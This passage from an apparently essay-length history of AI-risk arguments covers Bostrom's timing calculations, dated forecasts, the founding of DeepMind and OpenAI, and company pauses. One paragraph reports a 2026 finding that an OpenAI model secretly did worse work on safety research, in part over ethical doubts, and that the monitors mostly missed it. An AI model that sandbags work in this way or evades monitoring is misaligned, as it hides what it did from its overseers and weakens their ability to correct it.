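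If software efficiency began to double every month, a lead of just over two months would pass the threshold. Developers of open-weight models are already further behind than that. Judging by their public models, Anthropic and OpenAI are too close for either to pass it, even if efficiency doubled every two weeks and the required lead fell to one month.

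## Whether a rapid takeoff calls for haste or caution

People who expected a rapid takeoff disagreed about whether to try to make it happen sooner. They disagreed partly about facts, such as how dangerous waiting would be, and partly about whose lives count.

### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, compared the loss from spreading through space late with the loss from never doing so. He asked how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, could support:

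1. It contains about 10^13 stars.
2. With molecular nanotechnology, a civilisation could build computers around each star that carry out about 10^42 operations a second.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 operations a second, so the computers could run 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 simulated minds at once.
4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives. That is about 3 × 10^28 a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

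Anyone who doubts that a simulated mind is a person can use his more cautious figure. It assumes ten billion ordinary people around each star, and a second's delay still prevents more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that this calls for caution, although it seems to make an overwhelming case for haste. Extinction would lose all of a very long future, while a delay would lose only a small part of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, or ten million centuries, the future holds 10^45 lives, and each percentage point of extinction risk represents an expected loss of 10^43. A delay would have to last ten million years to lose as many. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in a billion. The number of people per star doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both losses equally.

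The result depends on valuing distant lives as much as present ones. If lives count for 1 percent less with each year into the future, the whole future is worth only about a hundred years at full value, and reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting.

His advice to them was "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Following this advice doesn't always mean waiting, because people can also go extinct while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a model by Binder that weighs the danger of launching too early against the danger of waiting. Suppose a superintelligence launched today has an 80 percent chance of turning out well, and another year of safety work would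 raise that to 81 percent. Waiting is better if the risk of some other catastrophe during that year is below about 1.2 percent. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought the other risks were very high and that work on an AI's goals achieved almost nothing. If he had been right on both points, this rule would have favoured haste.

### If only people now alive count

On a "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist, not because it prevents future people from existing. In 2003 Bostrom thought that if no one alive then could live to enjoy the distant future, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life, a disaster roughly comparable to world poverty or disease. But a Singularity or a cure for ageing might come in time for some of them, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent. They would then have a great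 deal to gain, but only if they survived long enough, which gives the person-affecting view a reason for speed that total utilitarianism lacks.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at about the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. That risk is around 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, then launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent.

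The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The table applies the same reasoning to other cases, two of which use the 3 percent yearly discount rate that Bostrom tries later in the paper.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97 percent |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33 percent |
| 1,400 years instead of 40, each year counting 3 percent less than the last | 44 percent |
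| The same, with life after superintelligence twice as good | 72 percent |

All these figures compare launching now with never launching, but most people who favour caution want a delay, so the important question is how much each extra year would reduce the risk. Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a delay. It gives everyone the same yearly risk of death, which is 2.5 percent for a life expectancy of 40 years. The actual figure is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are far from old age. At that rate, and with a 20 percent risk from the AI, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by about 0.6 percentage points. A total utilitarian would accept the same delay for a reduction of less than one in a billion.

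Even with the higher death rate, waiting is often the best choice in the model. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow. An early launch is better if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. A medical breakthrough would change these results by making long delays less deadly. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

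Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. He suggests that the work would advance very rapidly for several weeks or months, fairly rapidly for about a year, and more slowly after that. His recommendation, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to develop such a system quickly and then pause before full deployment.

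In one version of the model, developers also run safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. These tests identify very risky systems but don't distinguish well between moderate risks. If the risk stayed constant, a system with a 10 percent risk would pass three tests in a row 73 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk 51 percent of the time.

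A hard takeoff makes this plan much more difficult. If an AI can go from human level to superintelligence in days, its developers get their months of study only if they can stop it from improving itself, and what they learn from the weaker system may not apply to the stronger one. They also need their rivals to wait. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

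The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, a position he called "abhorrent". Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, and the paper leaves future generations for later work. Including them changes the conclusion from a delay of a few years to one that could reasonably last for centuries if the risk kept falling.

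### The nanotechnology deadline

The 2000 plan gave people another reason to hurry, whatever their view of future generations. Yudkowsky called nanotechnology "the primary deadline" and wrote that people couldn't "afford to be picky" about the kind of Singularity they got. He expected nanotechnology by about 2010 and would have been overjoyed to have until 2020.

By December 2026 nobody had built a machine that could assemble arbitrary objects atom by atom, let alone one that could copy itself. Governments and companies spent billions of dollars on research they called nanotechnology, but most of it went into materials, chemistry and electronics. Chipmakers used light to print transistors with parts a few nanometres across. Chemists built molecules that turn like motors, and three of them won the Nobel Prize for this work in 2016. Drug companies used tiny particles of fat to carry the genetic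 material in Covid-19 vaccines. Zyvex, a company founded to build Drexler's assemblers, came closest to the original idea. In 2022 it began selling a machine that makes patterns on silicon by removing individual hydrogen atoms, but the machine works slowly and only on a surface.

So the danger that was supposed to justify an early seed AI was almost absent for at least 26 years. If a small team had been able to build one by 2005, its members would have risked everyone's lives to avoid a war fought with nanotechnological weapons that nobody had. This mistake about the date doesn't show that such weapons are impossible or would be safe. AI might help people develop them, but that is a reason to prepare for nanotechnology after AI rather than to finish AI first.

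### The dated forecasts

Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. One of the more durable came from Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had doubted that anyone could solve Friendliness in the abstract. He gives even odds of human-level AI by 2028. According to a 2023 TIME interview, he first made this prediction more than two decades earlier, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had thought he was "pretty crazy", but by 2023 both expected human-level AI within five to twenty years.

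| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky: target for finishing a seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: AI at the existing rate of progress | 2020 | Too early |
| Legg: even odds of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |

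Whether the open forecasts come true may depend on definitions. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described the mathematical world as in disarray. But in OpenAI's October measurements, its agents failed more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. AI already exceeds the best humans at some kinds of work, but Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass them at everything.

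Vinge's forecast looks much better than it did ten years ago. He said that if there was going to be no Singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate the design work needed for further improvements. Processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, but chipmakers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing. Neural networks could use this power well, because their training consists largely of calculations that many processors can do at once.

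Vinge and Legg both relied on hardware trends, and their predicted dates have held up better than those based on a particular theory or project. This somewhat supports Moravec's view that programs follow once machines are powerful enough, though Vinge's prediction is weaker evidence because his range was 25 years wide.

### Whether smarter minds have better goals

In 1998 Yudkowsky argued for haste partly because he thought a superintelligence would discover the right morality and follow it. By 2010 he and his colleagues thought human values were too complicated for anyone to write down, but suggested that an AI might learn them by watching people and asking questions. They also warned against fixing one period's values permanently, because an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might still be fighting to bring back slavery.

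Language models have largely solved the problem of learning what people value, since they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Legg told TIME that this had removed one of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, and put the chance of solving the whole problem by 2028 at 70 percent. But Bostrom's objection from 1998 still applies, because a mind can understand what is good without wanting to do it. Developers therefore train models further to act on what they understand.

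Reports from 2026 suggest that this works, but not reliably. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, even though they had practised giving advice rather than facing dilemmas themselves. Training on cases very similar to the test also improved their scores, but it didn't help in separate audits. These results suggest that a model can learn reasons that carry over to new situations, and that a good score on one test may mean little. In December, Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

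In a more troubling failure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone, according to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 percent of the graded items when researchers presented the work as research to make AI more capable, but about 10 percent when they presented it as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, since some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers didn't find the exact cause.

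The newer model apparently had moral objections and acted on them in secret. This fits neither the hope that intelligence brings goodness nor the picture of an AI that doesn't care about ethics. It shows why a model's makers can't simply let it follow its own moral judgement. In its constitution, a January 2026 document describing how Claude should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to give priority for now to not undermining human oversight, because training may have given it mistaken values. Yudkowsky had similarly proposed in 2001 an AI that would treat its goals as possibly wrong and accept correction.

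People found these failures while they still had time to look for them. If each generation of AI trained the next within a few weeks, a new model might be finished before anyone had worked out why the last one misbehaved.

### Whether the argument hastened AI

Some of the people who warned about superintelligence may have helped bring it closer, and Legg is the clearest example. He worked for Goertzel at Webmind. TIME reported that he took his 2028 prediction seriously enough to return to university. He began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003 and called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

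In August 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute ran with Thiel's support, and met Thiel at his house. Thiel's venture fund became DeepMind's first major investor. In *The end is nigh*, Alton credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce them to Thiel.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI with several others in December 2015, partly because they worried, after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that one company would control the most powerful AI. Altman later said that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and, as DT Next reported, suggested that he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's strongest critics, so the compliment may have been partly a taunt. But the influence Altman described is plausible, since he was there when the decision was made.

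One objection to a large effect is that Legg, by his own account, was persuaded by Kurzweil's book. That reduces Yudkowsky's share of the responsibility but not that of the wider Singularity literature. A stronger objection is that deep learning would have succeeded anyway. The Toronto researchers who won the 2012 image contest with gaming chips didn't need the Singularity argument. Google already had a deep learning team by 2011, and its researchers led the work on the transformer. Once these methods made money, large companies had strong reasons to invest in them.

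The argument probably had more effect on when companies made the largest investments and who led them. OpenAI bet early on making language models much bigger, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 started a public race. Google had similar models but had been slow to release them. Without OpenAI, that race might have started months or a few years later. Michael Nielsen, the physicist who commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, has suggested that helping to create DeepMind and OpenAI was one of the largest effects of the concern about AI risk. Others think this was still a good outcome, because the companies' founders had at least thought about the danger, and people who hadn't would likely have led the field otherwise.

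### Who would build it and who would stop

The argument that someone else will build it anyway also helped to start these companies. In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky advised readers to assume that someone in any large group will do the thing the readers are worried about. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its constitution says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be among the leaders.

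Companies also use the argument for much smaller decisions. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 for anyone to run at home, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage competitors and make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company, and the programmer Simon Willison published it.

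The argument justifies building only if joining the race improves the outcome. Suppose a rival's superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of turning out well, and a more careful company's has a 60 percent chance. If the careful company joins and wins half the time, the average chance rises to 55 percent. But if the competition makes both companies hurry and lowers each one's chance by 10 percentage points, the average falls to 45 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent chance if the careful company had stayed out. OpenAI began as an answer to Google, and Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI, so people who believed the race was inevitable have added competitors to it.

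A separate argument for starting early concerns hardware. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that if the software came late, there might already be enough hardware to run many fast copies of it. An earlier AI would have fewer computers available, so its takeoff might be slower. In practice, early success with language models led companies to buy far more chips than they otherwise would have, so haste may have increased the supply of hardware instead of getting AI built while hardware was scarce.

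In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In 2001, Yudkowsky objected to Joy that whoever broke a ban would know less about safety. That objection no longer holds if careful builders would fail too, as he now believes. A ban would still be very hard to enforce, which is why he and Soares want governments to control the chips. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that the risks justify halting the development of more powerful AI.

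The heads of the leading companies want to slow down without stopping. In September 2026 Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On 30 November he called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human ability. The limits could rise as people became more capable and safety measures more trustworthy. Landymore reported that Altman still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

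On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on AI development, mainly because AI might soon build better versions of itself without human help. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. If this postponed the end of disease and ageing by six weeks, about seven million people would die in the meantime, or just under 0.1 percent of the world's population. Even someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore accept the delay if it raises everyone's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point.

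Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. This would make the cycle about 8 percent longer if each generation takes six months to develop, twice as long if it takes two weeks, and 15 times as long if it takes a day. The rule would slow Anthropic most in a hard takeoff, which is also when a rival that didn't wait could pull ahead fastest.
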